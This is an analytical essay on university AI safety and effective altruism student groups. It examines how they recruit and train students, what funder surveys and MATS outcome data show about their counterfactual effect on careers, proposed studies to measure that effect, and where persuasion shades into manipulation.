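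Even strong advocates expected returns to fall as a group grew. CEA quoted a memo by Buck Shlegeris, then a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund and chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. He was 80% confident that a suitable student should spend at least a full year's worth of work on organizing before graduating, but he limited that advice to groups with less than the equivalent of two full-time people. CEA had larger groups in mind. One of the program's managers was fairly confident that CEA would fund $3 million a year at a single campus by 2025 if someone found a good use for it, and suggested a team of ten or a small conference every week.

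The two invented universities show why the limit matters. Suppose each new organizer at the elite university reaches half of the remaining students above three standard deviations. The first organizer reaches about 200 of the 401, the second 100, the third 50 and the fourth 25. Suppose the first organizer at the large public university reaches only a fifth of its 248, because the crowd is bigger and more clubs compete for attention. That is still about 50 students, twice as many as the fourth organizer would reach at the elite university, so the fourth organizer would reach more students at the public one. If the bar is raised to four standard deviations, this first becomes true of the fifth organizer.

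I chose those rates for illustration, and slower ones would favor the elite university for longer.

If each organizer at the elite university reached a tenth of the remaining students, and the first organizer at the public university reached 4%, the elite university would stay ahead until the fifteenth organizer. Nobody has published a measurement of how fast returns fall.

Focus-university organizers rated CEA's support below that of other organizations. Organizers of younger groups rated both kinds of support more highly than full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford did, giving CEA's support 4.8 out of 7 against 4.2, and other organizations' support 5.4 against 5.1. CEA took this as a sign that outside support can help early-stage groups more. The differences are in the direction one would expect, though they are small, and organizers' ratings are very indirect evidence of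 effects on students' careers.

The returns from supporting a group arguably rise before they fall. A group with one overworked founder may produce nothing, as at Mississippi, while three reliable organizers can run courses every semester and train their successors. Stanford's EA group became largely inactive in 2016 and had a single active member for a few years, during which no one new became deeply engaged. CEA cited this as a reason to sustain groups at elite universities, but it illustrates equally well how much a campus loses when nobody is there to run a group, as is normal at less elite universities.

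Students at those universities may also be less likely to come across the field on their own. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, compared mathematics olympiad contestants who had performed equally well as teenagers. Those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Alex Bell and others (2019) on how exposure to innovation influences who becomes an inventor. If exposure matters in AI safety too, an introductory course adds more where students would otherwise never hear of the subject. A course can't remove financial obstacles, though. Many olympiad medalists who want to study in the United States or Britain can't afford to.

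CEA's later practice suggests one way to combine the two approaches. After ending its focus university program, it returned to top universities with a smaller pilot for EA groups. Joris, who ran its university groups team, said, speaking for himself, that he thought most of the talented people EA would want were not at these few institutions. But he favored putting some of the team's additional effort there because its basic support already reached hundreds of organizers worldwide. He estimated that the pilot took about 20% of the team's time and broad support at least 30%.

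It makes sense to pay for the cheap first steps everywhere, then spend more where a group has the most able students to work with. For AI safety, those first steps are missing at 63 of the top 100 American universities, while the groups at Harvard and MIT already share a seven-figure grant. A donor who accepted Joris's reasoning would next fund a new group, provided someone on campus was able and willing to run it.

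## How a campus group turns interest into a career

A student who starts a group can follow an existing method. In *The Tree of Life* (2022), Stanford undergraduate Gabriel Mukobi set out his plan for a new group called Stanford AI Alignment and invited others to copy it. Organizers at Georgia Tech and Harvard were already trying versions of the same method. Mukobi drew the plan as a tree, with height standing for time and commitment and width for the number of people. The soil was everyone at Stanford the group might reach. The roots were a reading group to find the students with real interest, the trunk was training for those who stayed, and the branches were jobs and professional contacts.

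Mukobi called the roots a "funnel". Recruiters often use the word for the whole sequence from first email to job, with fewer people left at each stage. They call moving from one stage to the next a "conversion", regardless of how the person was persuaded.

The plan grew out of problems at Stanford's EA club. When the club advertised a dinner with a speaker on AI, people the organizers had never met turned up, including some who had heard of the club's EA course and decided not to apply. Some students in the club had concluded that AI was the most pressing problem but felt they lacked the skills and opportunities to work on it. So Mukobi wanted to make it easy for newcomers to get involved and to give students who were already convinced a long period of training.

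In June 2023 he added a note saying that the group's first year had gone well but diverged significantly from parts of the plan. The post is therefore good evidence of what organizers wanted each stage to do, but weaker evidence of what happened.

### Mailing lists and free food

The plan began with emails to university-wide lists and to student clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, along with short pitches at the start of professors' classes. Timing mattered because students fill their schedules in the first weeks of term. The invitation would offer free food and books. Students who came would hear a talk of about 20 minutes, discuss it, and learn that the field needed people with many kinds of skills. Before they left, organizers would ask them to write their names and email addresses on a form.

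A Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023 describes recruitment at Stanford. In September 2022 Mukobi emailed the university's student lists about a student-led seminar that counted for course credit, and promised free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He wrote that AI could bring a world without disease or poverty, or could cause human extinction. The group also gave away books, though it dropped Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by Bostrom surfaced.

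Far more people drop out here than at any later stage, and the group learns almost nothing about them because it has no record of who deleted its emails. Organizers can still compare channels. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the Georgia Tech organizers rated mailing lists for particular degrees and majors as the best return on effort, ahead of campus screens and word of mouth. They also sponsored a track at a campus hackathon, and about half the people who submitted a project to it later took the introductory fellowship or became engaged members. That rate is very high, but people who submit an AI safety project were probably already interested.

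The sign-up form is the start of a contact database. Stanford's organizers planned to write back asking when each person was free and whether they preferred technical or policy topics, then sort them into discussion groups. Organizers can use the same list to follow up with absentees and invite people to the next activity. The Georgia Tech organizers advise other groups to keep contact directories and written instructions for routine jobs, so that the group can keep running when its leaders graduate and take what they know with them.

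### The introductory fellowship

Mukobi saw the reading group partly as a test. He expected a significant number of students to leave, mostly because they would discover that they did not want to work on AI safety, and he thought this was fine. He worried more about promising students who left because they were busy or bored, or felt they did not belong. To keep them, he planned to group students with similar backgrounds and send reminders a day or two before each meeting. Students would also write a question in a shared spreadsheet after finishing the reading, so the rest of the group could see who had done it.

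The Anchorage Daily News article reports that 100 students had completed Stanford AI Alignment's introductory and intermediate discussions by mid-2023. This count doesn't give a completion rate without the number of students who started.

Groups have since made the course easier to finish. MIT AI Alignment runs an eight-week version in which about ten people meet in its office with two facilitators. The group serves dinner and assigns no outside work. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) also fits all the work into two hours a week, half for reading and half for discussion, and describes the program as a first step in exploring a research career. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative is considering moving the reading into its sessions too. For now, it suggests starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people and expecting five or six to remain.

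Organizers also turn people away. The Harvard group says on its page for the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* that more than a hundred people apply each semester and that it has accepted around half.

In 2024–25, the Georgia Tech group ran its course as 16 discussion groups of six to eight people, or roughly 96 to 128 places. Fewer than a fifth of the participants, about 25 people at most, became engaged members. But more than 90% of the organizers and engaged members had taken the course.

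At Stanford, students who finished the training, were still interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become Core Members. The group would then shift from testing students to keeping them, and would do everything it could to get each of them an impactful job. Mukobi also wanted organizers to select for students who cared about safety at this stage, because the same training could help someone make AI more powerful. He thought the group would do more good than harm even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, because industry already employs so many people to make AI more capable that one more adds little. That may well be true of an average engineer, but it is less reassuring about the exceptional students the groups most want.

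### One-to-one conversations

Core Members would meet an organizer, or someone already working in the field, once a week to once a month. Mukobi estimated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour conversations and run one event. Four such organizers could look after 64 people in the course and 20 Core Members. Reading groups take about 15 minutes of organizer time per student each week, and a weekly conversation takes 30, so organizers have to choose whom to talk to.

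Leaders of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative hold about four conversations a week with new people, and the group calls these conversations "probably your most underused tool". They reason that a student who is thinking of giving up a conventional career has particular doubts that a blog post or lecture won't address. In one of the group's success stories, co-director Yixiong Hao had dinner with a student named Parv and brought him into the organizing team over the following week. Parv later completed the Astra Fellowship, a research program, and became chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Success stories like this one leave out the conversations that led nowhere, so they don't show how often the approach works.

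The Georgia Tech organizers look for achievement in a student's own field, clear reasoning, reliability and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes. They advise telling promising people that they would make good organizers, since raising someone's ambitions can be self-fulfilling. They also report that almost every member who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed interest early on. They conclude from this that groups should spend their time on a few motivated people. But students who were keen from the start are also the most likely to have entered the field without the group, so it is unclear how much the group changed.

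### Retreats and conferences

Stanford's plan reserved retreats, workshops and visits by well-known guests for Core Members. Outside organizations also run events for students. The Global Challenges Project, for example, holds three-day workshops on existential risk and pays participants' expenses. A campus organizer's main job at this stage is to decide whom to encourage.

The most detailed account by a student comes from an EA club. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) describes taking Columbia EA's introductory course as a first-year student and then asking the organizers how to get more involved. They told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people who build longtermist groups. (Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future.) Three months after joining, he flew to both. He had about thirty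 one-to-one conversations at the conference. At the retreat, almost everyone he spoke to called AI safety the most important cause, and he went home agreeing with them. Soon afterwards he became the club's president.

Several months later, he reread some criticisms of EA and decided that he had been duped. He now argues that retreats leave newcomers no time to check what they hear. But a questionnaire on the last day of the retreat would have recorded him as a success.

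Banerjee also describes his own experience as an organizer. In the last week of a course he led, he asked the participants which problem they thought was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. In the club's records, those three would look like students who had lost interest, though nobody had invited them to anything else.

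### Research programs and jobs

Organizers at Georgia Tech say there is no "obvious next thing" to do after the introductory fellowship. Most people who complete it are not yet good enough for a program like MATS, and mentors on campus are scarce.

In March 2025 the organizers started study groups built around ARENA, a demanding course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Eight people had joined when *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* described the groups, and a majority planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. A year later about 40 people had taken part, but only two still worked with the group, though some of the others may be doing safety work elsewhere. The organizers decided that such a hard curriculum fails without frequent contact, and they replaced the program with workshops of two or three hours.

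The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative also asked people who had finished the introductory course to pick a mentor from SPAR's project list and spend a week or two on a related idea. It offered to help them approach a supervisor. Nobody continued independently. The group is unsure whether this is a problem worth solving, since future contributors will need to take the initiative at some point. That is a fair point about researchers, but it also gives the group a reason not to find out whether better supervision would have kept more participants.

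A University of Chicago organizer who commented on the 2025 report was more hopeful. The organizer's group gives inexperienced students a first research project, which the organizer thought could help them qualify for a job at a safety organization about a year sooner. The whole path would still take at least three years, far longer than the five to nine months Kairos expects for its best organizers. Another organizer replied that nearly all the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with their group already had some research exposure. On that view, the useful thing a group can add is a first publication on AI safety.

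Campus groups report where their members are placed. Georgia Tech's list includes METR, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives, MATS, SPAR projects and grants from Coefficient Giving, so it mixes careers with placements that last a few months. MIT AI Alignment advertises more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, and 43 papers by members and alumni, but these figures don't measure how many people found work in AI safety.

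### Beliefs, plans and jobs

When a group says it brought someone into AI safety, it may mean that the person now worries about AI, intends to work in the field, or already does. Banerjee's case shows how quickly a belief can change back. A plan to work in the field takes a little more commitment, but it is easy to state. Of the 33 people who took Georgia Tech's first AI safety course, in spring 2022, the organizers counted about 15 who planned to work in the field. A first-year student who changes plans may not look for a full-time job for another three years, so a group that reports annually will be tempted to count plans.

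A job at an AI safety organization is better evidence that a student has started a career in the field, but it does not show that the student's views changed. Some people take these jobs because they like machine learning, and others were already worried about AI before university.

These changes can also happen without a campus group. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, an organizer describes entering George Washington University in 2023 expecting to major in political science. During 2024, reading and an online course helped convince them that very powerful AI was coming. In summer 2025 they interned at a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI safety, and they then founded the university's first student group focused on AI policy. If a group had existed in 2023, the student would probably have joined it, and its organizers could have listed the internship among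 their placements.

### The cost of one additional job

The group's counterfactual effect is therefore the number that matters to a donor. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. It can differ greatly from the number of placements, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a group reaches 1,000 students in a year. A hundred enroll in its course, 50 finish, and five eventually take jobs in AI safety. If three of the five would have taken such jobs anyway, the group added two people to the field. On a budget of $40,000, it spent $8,000 for each person who took a job, or $20,000 for each person it added.

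Suppose the organizers want better results the next year, so they admit more students who already know the field. More students finish the course and eight take jobs, but seven of the eight would have done so anyway.

| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Students reached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Enrolled in the course | 100 | 100 |
| Finished it | 50 | 70 |
| Took AI safety jobs | 5 | 8 |
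| Would have taken them anyway | 3 | 7 |
| Additional jobs | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per job | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost per additional job | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The group's effect has halved, even though every figure it can observe has held steady or improved. The drop shows in the row counting people who would have taken the jobs anyway, a number no organizer can get from a contact list.

The $40,000 may also leave out labor. Four organizers who each work ten hours a week for 30 weeks put in 1,200 hours. At $25 an hour, the low end of Open Philanthropy's usual pay for graduate organizers, their time would be worth $30,000. If the organizers are volunteers, counting their time raises the total to $70,000, or $35,000 for each additional job in the first year.

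Before-and-after figures don't show how much of a change a course caused. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), a report on a course that was not tied to any one campus, puts the share of participants working on AI safety at 5% before the course and 37% later. People who apply for an alignment course are often considering the field already, so some of that increase would have happened anyway. The effect of a course or group also depends on what else is available to students, which changes over time. In 2022 a Stanford student might have had few other ways to learn about AI safety, but by fall 2025 the university offered a regular course on it with lectures, quizzes and a final project (Stanford, 2025).

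### How a target changes what organizers do

Mukobi planned to judge the group mainly by how many students it steered into AI safety work who would not otherwise have done it, but he thought that maximizing this number alone was "probably a bad strategy". He proposed to weigh it against how skilled those students turned out to be, the sense of community in the group, and its reputation at Stanford.

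The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, explained the temptation in a reply to Banerjee's post. He wrote that people want their local group to succeed, and that they can track the "number of new AI safety researchers" much more easily than the number of people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. (A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, another forum post, quotes the passage as MacAskill's.)

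Banerjee's own conduct fits this description. He gave his time to the two students who had named AI safety. He also hosted a retreat for newcomers from four universities. He thought the social side had gone well but felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take EA seriously, even though he knew that wasn't necessarily the goal. He had absorbed an idea of what good organizers achieve, and nothing in his account suggests that a donor had set him a quota.

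That was an EA club, which is supposed to help people work out for themselves how to do the most good. If it counts only those who choose AI safety, it isn't measuring how well it does this. As a remedy, MacAskill suggested that AI safety have its own movement. For dedicated AI safety groups, the count comes much closer to measuring what they are meant to achieve. Stanford AI Alignment, for example, says part of its mission is to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety".

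Even so, a dedicated group that tries to raise its count will tend to favor students who would have entered the field anyway, as in the second year of the example. It may also prefer a three-month fellowship that it can report this year to a doctorate that would make the student more useful in six years. And it records a student who studies the arguments carefully and decides against the field as a dropout, just like one who simply stopped attending.

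Organizers could easily fix some of this by asking applicants what they already plan to do, and asking again a few years after the course. They could also put the same questions to the people they turn away, whose email addresses they already have. At Georgia Tech, that group included about 92 applicants to the technical course in fall 2025 alone. Comparing the two groups would overstate the course's effect, because organizers presumably admit the stronger applicants.

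## Whether campus groups change careers

Coefficient Giving has tried to measure the effect of its grants by asking people in or near the field how they got there. In its two long surveys, run in 2020 and 2023 when it was called Open Philanthropy, many respondents credited student groups. But nearly all the respondents had the kind of career the funder hoped for, so while the surveys are good evidence that groups are a common route into the field, they don't reliably show how many people would have stayed out without them.

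### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey between September and November 2020 to help Open Philanthropy choose its grants. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who seemed likely to do an unusual amount of good for the long-term future. Roughly, a person qualified if the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep that person from being shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) answered. That is an excellent response rate for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours, though respondents were paid $200 each. A high response rate doesn't correct for how the invitees were chosen, however, and some of the advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about.

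Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of similar people, such as siblings or classmates, and then picked the top four. Later they rated 34 organizations, authors and meeting places on a scale from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot". Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points, with 10 for "helped a lot", 3 for "helped", 1 for "slightly helped" and the equivalent negative points for hindrance. It also calculated a version that weighted respondents by its guess at how much good their careers would do.

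The ranking of influences depends a good deal on how people are asked. EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered in their own words, but fourth or seventh, depending on the measure, when they worked from the list of 34. Open Philanthropy moved up from 13th or 15th place to first or second. Rose suggests mostly ignoring that result, since respondents knew who was asking and the funder could see who had given each answer. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one influence as a top factor but later chose a different one over it from the list.

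In the survey, 155 respondents had been in contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 groups in total. Four universities had a dominant share of the points, as CEA noted when it argued for focus universities. Readers can work out how the remaining points were divided by subtracting Open Philanthropy's published shares from one another.

| Groups | Share of points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
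| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| The other 11 universities in the world top 15 | 12% | 8% |
| Universities outside the top 15 | 8% | 15% |
| Groups outside universities | 36% | 24% |

On the weighted measure, the other 11 top universities, including Princeton and MIT, scored lower than universities outside the top 15, which suggests that selective admission alone does not explain the success of the top four. Open Philanthropy's list of top universities left out Berkeley. Adding it would put the top universities outside the leading four slightly ahead, at 12% against 11%, but still far behind those four. Rose attributes the leading four's advantage to the age of their groups. They were older, some of the others started in 2016 or later, and most of the effects in the survey date from 2015 to 2018. He concluded that there might be room for much more impact at Princeton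 and MIT. The same reasoning would apply to any university with a young group, selective or not. The smaller shares rest on few people, so a handful of different answers could reverse their order.

A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they said helped them, and some said running the group was what mattered. A group may therefore do much more for its few organizers than for the many students who take its course.

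### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal published results from the second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. Bergal doesn't say how many people her team invited. As in 2020, respondents named their four main career influences without a list to choose from, so they could answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

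Respondents named university groups most often (82 people, or 25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (66), EA conferences (38), and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky (37), an early advocate of work on AI risk. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

University groups' first place depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, which Bergal calls somewhat subjective. All university groups share one row, but each writer has a separate one. Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander have 101 mentions in total. Some respondents surely named more than one of the six, so between 37 and 101 people named at least one. A single row for writing might have ranked above university groups.

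The 60% is even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy paid for many of the field's best-known programs, so a large share of people in the field would have passed through one even if the programs had changed nobody's plans.

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity-building, and that knowing who was asking may have brought funded programs to mind. Most of these problems would push the 25% figure up. She says the team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data.

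### Mostly EA groups

In 2020, nearly all of the 66 groups were EA groups. Open Philanthropy mentions an AI safety reading group only as an example of a few that were devoted to a single topic.

The 2023 table doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups. But Bergal says it mainly captures effects from 2020 to 2022, and in early 2022 most university groups with substantial AI safety activities were still EA clubs. She adds that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through EA. So most of the 82 were probably thinking of an EA club or an AI course run by one.

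Bergal also collected career stories from nine people, whom she admits she cherry-picked to some extent. Three say EA groups at Cambridge, Oxford and the University of Queensland influenced them. Three others came through AI safety circles at Harvard. One of these, Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, thinks that without the Harvard AI Safety Team he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do."

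Kaufman's story is evidence that a dedicated AI safety group can change a career, but one story can't establish how often this happens. Neither survey can establish it for the nearly 100 groups that Kairos now supports. An EA club in 2021 gave students a whole philosophy and a circle of friends, while many of today's groups offer a six-week course. The newer groups could be less effective, or more effective because they recruit students who already care about AI.

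### Who is missing

Suppose a survey of all 100 people working in a field finds that 25 name a student group as a main influence. The groups could have either increased or reduced the number of people in the field, and the survey result would be the same. If 20 of the 25 would otherwise have done something else, the groups raised the total from 80 to 100. If all but one would have come anyway, the groups added one person. If the groups persuaded 20 people but also put off 30 students who would have entered the field on their own, they reduced the total from 110 to 100.

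Rose says the 2020 data are mostly about success stories. Few respondents reported that anything had hindered them, but anyone an organizer had driven away completely would not have been invited to respond. In its open *EA Survey 2020*, which about ten times as many people took, Rethink Priorities asked what had harmed people's involvement in EA. It cautions against comparing those answers with the positive ones to find a net effect, because the two questions covered different things. An EA survey is also unlikely to reach many people who have left.

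Memory is another weakness. A person who now works on AI safety tends to remember the dinner where they first heard about it and forget the podcast that would have drawn them in a month later. But some of the stories describe a chain of events that is hard to dismiss. At a 2022 workshop, Max Nadeau met a researcher who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp. He stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of three days, then became an intern at Redwood, where he met the person who later offered him a job at Open Philanthropy. Without the workshop, his first few years in the field would almost certainly have gone differently. But he had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime, so he might have entered the field anyway.

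### What the multiplier argument needs

Bergal's case for recruiting is often called the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher with 40 working years ahead spends one of them persuading an equally able friend to join the field, and the friend would never have joined otherwise. The two then contribute 79 years instead of 40. On these numbers, the attempt is worthwhile on average if it has more than a one in 40 chance of adding a whole career. That is a low bar, and it would be even lower for the effort Bergal has in mind, which is less than a year.

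If the friend would have entered the field six months later anyway, the researcher has spent a year to gain half a year, and would have to speed up more than two such people to gain more time than was spent. This case is realistic. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that people she knew at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. She also said this led to a summer fellowship, so the full effect may have been larger.

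Short timelines also make recruitment harder to justify. If only the next five years matter, spending a year persuading a friend can add at most four years of the friend's work, so the attempt needs a better than one in four chance of success to be worthwhile. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Others replied that much of the useful work isn't research, and that some students have become useful within a year.

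Based on her evidence, Bergal thinks many of the people large AI safety organizations are now hiring would do more good by founding capacity-building organizations or joining them early. She concedes that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. The surveys don't provide one either, since they contain no estimate of how many careers a grant added.

She also lists ways capacity-building can do harm. Recruiters can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of serious harm. Her best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the bad, but she presents this as an overall impression and does not address most of the counterarguments.

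### Where recruits end up

Nobody publishes data on the later jobs of campus group members as a whole. The closest figures come from MATS, which takes people at a much later stage than campus groups do. In 2024, MATS reported on 72 people from its first four programs, 46% of those it could have heard from. Of the 72, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, which means making AI systems do what people intend or limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

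MATS first reported the capabilities figure as 7%, then corrected it because two of the people counted had not finished one of those four programs in time and two others had answered late. Including the two late answers would make it three of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thinks that would be misleading because other late answers are missing too. The people who never answered create more uncertainty. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 are known to have been in alignment work, so the true share in alignment work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

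Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally chose the alignment category, so "capabilities" also doesn't mean "employed by an AI company". A later MATS survey, from 2025, has a column for leading AI companies, but its numbers are hard to use. Of the 106 alumni whom MATS could match to a cohort, about 95% appear under AI safety organizations and about 81% under AI companies, so at least three-quarters must appear under both. MATS's summary gives a lower share at safety organizations, 50% to 80% or more depending on the cohort. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

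### Does recruitment feed the AI companies?

In 2026, one reader of Bergal's post worried that training programs send people into capabilities work and so bring dangerous AI closer. Another replied with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The actual split among people leaving such programs favors safety much more. In the 2024 MATS figures, leaving out independent researchers, about three people went into capabilities for every 100 who took safety jobs. A commenter from MATS gave a higher figure from data that follow alumni over time, one in capabilities for every eight in safety, or about 12 per 100. The same commenter thought that one additional safety researcher might make up for 100 additional capabilities researchers.

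On that view, even the worse ratio is excellent. But the ratio of researchers is only a stand-in for whether safety work will be ready when dangerous systems arrive. In the invented example, the program makes the capabilities workforce 5% larger and the safety workforce 50% larger. That is a good trade if safety research is the bottleneck, but a bad one if most safety research achieves little and the lost time could have gone to regulation.

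Other critics dispute which outcomes count as good. One argued that research which makes today's systems more reliable can also speed up their development, without solving the problem of controlling much more capable ones. Someone who holds that view might count Gabriel Wu's job on alignment at OpenAI as a harm. Another commenter wanted to judge programs by the incentives their recruits end up facing. Programs would count as harmful if they place people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI, and as good if they help others understand the situation.

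The broadest charge was that concern about AI catastrophe helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If capacity-building is blamed for those companies, its record so far may be strongly negative. Defenders replied that it should then also get credit for the whole movement that takes the risks seriously, and that the companies had probably not sped up AI development enough to outweigh this. They also argued, much as Mukobi had at Stanford, that a few more recruits can hardly accelerate an industry that already attracts so much money and talent.

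Donors who favor elite recruitment can't easily argue that recruits would make no difference at an AI company, because they would also have to claim that the same people will transform safety research. The argument about the founding of the AI companies has little bearing on student groups, most of which started years later.

### A study that could settle it

Comparing universities that have groups with universities that don't would be misleading, because a campus where someone cared enough to start a group would probably have sent more people into AI safety even without the group.

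A lottery would help test whether campus groups change careers. Suppose the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found a willing founder at each of its 36 priority schools, then randomly chose 18 to help immediately and helped the other 18 two years later. Researchers would follow a random sample of students enrolled across the 36 campuses during those two years, whether or not they joined a group, and check their jobs five years later. Some founders in the second half would start early without help, and some in the first half would give up, so the researchers should compare the campuses by their lottery assignment.

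Such a trial could detect an effect as large as donors hope for. If each campus without a group sends one person a year into the field and each group adds two, the totals among everyone enrolled would be about 108 people from the first 18 campuses and 36 from the rest. If a group added only one person every five years, the totals would be about 43 and 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small random sample would miss nearly all of the few students who enter the field, so the researchers would also need to search public career profiles and the records of employers and training programs.

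Another test would be to compare applicants who just missed a place with those who just got one. Harvard's group turns away about half of those who apply to its course. The strongest applicants it rejects should closely resemble the weakest it accepts, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect the course. MATS could make the same comparison. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 program, and about 120 got offers. MATS screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. Mentors then ranked the applicants who reached the last stage and waitlisted some who just missed an offer. But the comparison at MATS would measure how much the program helps people who are already well qualified, and a first course could have a very different effect.

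Campus groups could compare accepted and rejected applicants more reliably if they chose among borderline applicants by lottery. A single group would have far too few such applicants. If 5% of rejected applicants and 10% of accepted ones later worked in AI safety, a study would need about 435 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Kairos network could supply enough if each of its nearly 100 groups contributed nine or ten borderline applicants.

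Either study should also count the students who go to work on AI capabilities and those who leave with a lower opinion of AI safety. Job outcomes would take years to appear, but a rougher check is possible much sooner. If Kairos records where SPAR applicants study, it could see whether applications from a university rise after a group opens there.

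## When persuasion becomes conversion

Evidence that a group changed someone's career doesn't show how the group did it. The student may have found the arguments convincing, or may have wanted to keep new friends. Critics call it conversion when the friends and the atmosphere influenced the student more than the arguments did.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An organizer who informs a student describes what people claim about AI risk, including the objections, and leaves the conclusion open. One who persuades wants the student to reach a particular conclusion, and offers reasons that the organizer believes and the student can examine. One who manipulates also wants a particular conclusion but gets it some other way, such as by hiding what is going on, making a weak argument look strong, or making it unpleasant to disagree. A campus group does nothing wrong merely by trying to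 persuade. A lecturer who shows students the death rates of smokers is also trying to change their minds, and hardly anyone objects.

Philosophers disagree about what the manipulative methods have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, often because the influence is hidden. In the second, it is trickery, such as passing off bad reasons as good ones. In the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Each account misses clear cases. Nagging and peer pressure are seldom hidden and don't have to involve a trick, while a well-hidden influence puts no noticeable pressure on its target. Some philosophers therefore accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure.

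There is also disagreement about whether a manipulator has to know that the reasons they give are bad. This matters on campus because most organizers presumably believe what they tell students. If manipulation requires this knowledge, a sincere organizer who persuades a student with a poor argument is not a manipulator, but the student still ends up with a badly grounded belief. Most of what the critics describe fits this case. They complain about how students came to their beliefs, and only occasionally about an organizer's honesty.

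### Four tests

The first test of a recruiting method is whether it would work as well for a false claim. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, under good conditions, it favors whoever is right. An engaging documentary can serve either side equally well. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. But debate lacks those good conditions when a first-year student argues with someone who has a professor's notes, and the student may lose whether or not the claim is true.

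It also matters whether the student has the time and material to check the argument. The Slate Star Codex essay lists minimum conditions for a useful debate, including that no audience is keeping score and that both people can look up simple facts. The essay describes its author changing his mind about various things in his life, but never in a single moment.

Another test is whether a student who disagrees suffers socially, for example by losing friends or the organizers' attention. The last test is whether the recruiter would be willing to tell students about the method. If the method would stop working once students were told, it probably depends on their not knowing.

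Failing a test is a warning sign but doesn't prove manipulation. Free pizza, for example, would draw students to a meeting about anything, true or false, but it doesn't change what they think about AI once they are there. Peer pressure is often completely open, so a method can pass a test of openness and still fail another test badly.

| Practice | Would it work as well for a false claim? | Can the student check? | Does disagreeing cost anything? | Would the recruiter disclose it? |
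|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted introduction | Yes, if the delivery does the persuading | Yes, afterwards | Little | Perhaps not |
| Contact database that students don't know about | Yes | Not what it says about them | Little | Has chosen not to |
| Syllabus that ends in one conclusion | Yes, if it leaves out good objections | Yes, between meetings | Depends on the facilitator | Yes, by publishing it |
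| Five-day retreat | Largely | Hardly, until it is over | Possibly a lot | The program, but perhaps not its effect |

### Scripts and contact records

In the 2022 forum post *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a writer named Theo reported that some EA group organizers introduced people to EA by reading from prepared scripts. They also kept notes on their conversations with students, without asking permission, in the kind of software salespeople use to track customers. Theo and several friends found this repellent. One friend said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to win him over with a speech someone else had written. Theo was especially struck that the organizers didn't think any of it was odd.

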